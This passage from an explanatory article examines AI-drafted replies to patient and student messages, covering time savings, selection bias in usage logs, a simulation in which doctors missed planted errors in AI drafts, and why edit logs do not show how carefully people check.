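|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 390 | 302 | 227 |
| Seconds before starting the reply | 34 | 54 | 53 |
| Seconds writing | 88 | 100 | 74 |
| Seconds in total | 157 | 171 | 153 |
| Words sent | 34 | 37 | 54 |

Doctors who kept a substantial part of the draft wrote for 14 seconds less than those who started blank, but they took 19 seconds longer to begin, presumably because they were reading the draft. The total times did not differ detectably. The researchers' main comparison also leaves out the 302 replies for which doctors opened the draft and then discarded most of it, and these took the longest. The average for the two draft groups, weighted by size, was roughly 163 seconds, slightly more than for a blank reply.

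Doctors who kept the draft's text sent longer replies than those who started blank, 54 words compared with 34. The drafts themselves were similar in length, with medians of 53 and 49 words. In the experiment with letters to a legislator, short drafts led to shorter letters. Both results are consistent with writers anchoring on the draft's length, though the Dutch doctors may also have chosen drafts when they had more to say. It is unknown whether patients are better off with the longer replies.

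Less effort may matter more to doctors than less time. In one study in Hu's review, 162 health professionals who got drafts spent as long reading and writing as before, but reported lower workload and less exhaustion. The study had no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool could explain some of the improvement.

### How selection distorts the savings

Neither the New York nor the Dutch figures come from an experiment. The staff decided which messages to answer from a draft, and the messages they chose probably differed from the rest. Suppose an easy reply takes 200 seconds and a hard one 400, and a draft makes no difference to either. If 34.5% of the replies from drafts are easy, they take 331 seconds on average. If only 22.5% of the others are easy, they average 355. A moderate preference for using drafts on easy messages could thus produce the whole New York saving. (This treats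 the medians as averages, but the reasoning is the same.)

The bias can also hide a real time saving if doctors use drafts for long explanations, which would have taken longer than other replies anyway. There is a hint of this in the longer messages in the Dutch logs, but logs can't show how long the same reply would have taken without a draft.

Random assignment solves the problem if the analysis counts everyone who was offered a draft, including those who ignored it. Mahinpei's team did this with comments on students' answers and found that drafts added time. Wang and colleagues did it with tutors, so their 4-point gain is more trustworthy than a comparison between sessions in which tutors pressed the button and sessions in which they didn't. The closest study in Hu's review gave some doctors drafts earlier than others. Doctors with drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying,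 and their replies were longer.

A hospital could easily run the better test by hiding the draft for a random half of messages and comparing the total time staff spend on each half. It would have to include the messages that nobody answers, since reading an unneeded draft also takes time.

### Drafts with planted errors

Low use limits the harm bad drafts can do, but some still get through. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

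The 20 doctors each saw four faulty drafts and, on average, failed to correct two thirds of them, or about 53 of 80 in total. At least 13 doctors missed any given error, and only one dealt with all four. Although the doctors were experts in the subject, their failure rate was almost the same as that of Skitka's students, who followed 65% of the wrong instructions from a cockpit aid.

According to the medical reference service epocrates, doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They left about 67% uncorrected, so they must have edited roughly a quarter of the drafts without fixing the error.

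Nearly a quarter of the drafts the doctors handled were faulty, yet afterwards 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The simulation may overstate or understate the danger in practice. The patients were not the doctors' own, so the doctors had no memory of them to contradict the draft, and a mistake would harm no one. In a real clinic, the doctor knows the patients better but has a longer queue, and probably encounters errors less often and so has less reason to look for them. The simulation included only four errors, so the share that doctors missed also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

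### Who chooses, and what a mistake costs

Tutors sent three quarters of LearnLM's drafts unchanged, while staff at one hospital sent 2.6% of theirs unchanged or nearly unchanged. A difference in model quality is unlikely to explain a gap that large. LearnLM had the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the probable misunderstanding, which is nearly everything a tutor needs for a one-line message. A doctor's reply may depend on information that isn't in the model's instructions, such as a plan or last month's examination.

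| | When help appears | Who decides to use it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor CoPilot | When the tutor presses a button | Tutor | 29% of sessions |
| LearnLM | For every message | Tutor must respond to each draft | 74.4% sent unchanged |
| Groningen | For every message | Doctor | 58% opened, 25% kept 10% or more |
| New York | For every message | Doctor or other staff | 19.4% used |

The tutors also had to act on each draft, and approving it was easiest, whereas a doctor can ignore the draft and start with a blank reply. The same model could therefore seem more popular in the tutors' arrangement than in the doctors'.

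Mistakes also differ in how much harm they can do. A student who reads a wrong number in a tutor's question can ask the tutor about it a few seconds later, but a patient may act on a wrong answer about medicine without writing back. In one simulation in Hu's review, cancer specialists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's unedited drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. The earlier rule about when checking is worthwhile implies that a doctor should check much more than a tutor does, even if errors are equally common.

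Choosing not to use a draft protects patients from its mistakes more reliably than checking it does. Suppose that 2% of drafts contain a serious error and that doctors catch a third of the errors in the drafts they use. If they start from a draft in 200 of 1,000 replies, two or three errors will reach patients. If they use drafts for all 1,000, about 13 will. This calculation leaves out the mistakes doctors make in their own replies, so it doesn't show that using fewer drafts is safer overall. But a hospital that persuades its staff to use more drafts also needs them to get better at checking.

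### What logs cannot show

Hospitals and tutoring companies have logs of every draft, edit and reply, but these logs aren't a reliable record of how carefully people check. A low number of edits could mean that the drafts were good or that people checked them poorly, as with the employee's edits to her emails.

The simulation with doctors also shows that an edited draft has not necessarily been checked. The record shows an edit whether a doctor checked every line or only softened the greeting and missed a wrong dose. A hospital that counted edited drafts as reviewed would have included about a quarter of the responses to Biro's faulty drafts, even though they still contained the error.

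Response time is hardly more informative about whether doctors check a draft. Dutch doctors took a median of 53 seconds to start a reply from a draft, but they may have spent that time checking it against the patient's record or answering a colleague's question.

Logs also don't show the influence of drafts that people reject. If a doctor reads a draft, chooses a blank reply and then recommends the appointment the draft proposed, but in her own words, the software records the draft as unused. It may also record a draft as used when a doctor opened it by accident and deleted it, which Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspected in some of the cases where almost none of the text survived.

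Interviews can fill some of these gaps, but the doctors in the simulation mostly trusted drafts they had failed to correct, so people's own accounts of their checking also need testing. A hospital would learn more by having a second doctor compare a random sample of sent replies with the patients' records, without knowing which replies began as drafts. If replies from drafts contained more errors than the others, the first doctors' checking was not good enough, whatever edits the log recorded.
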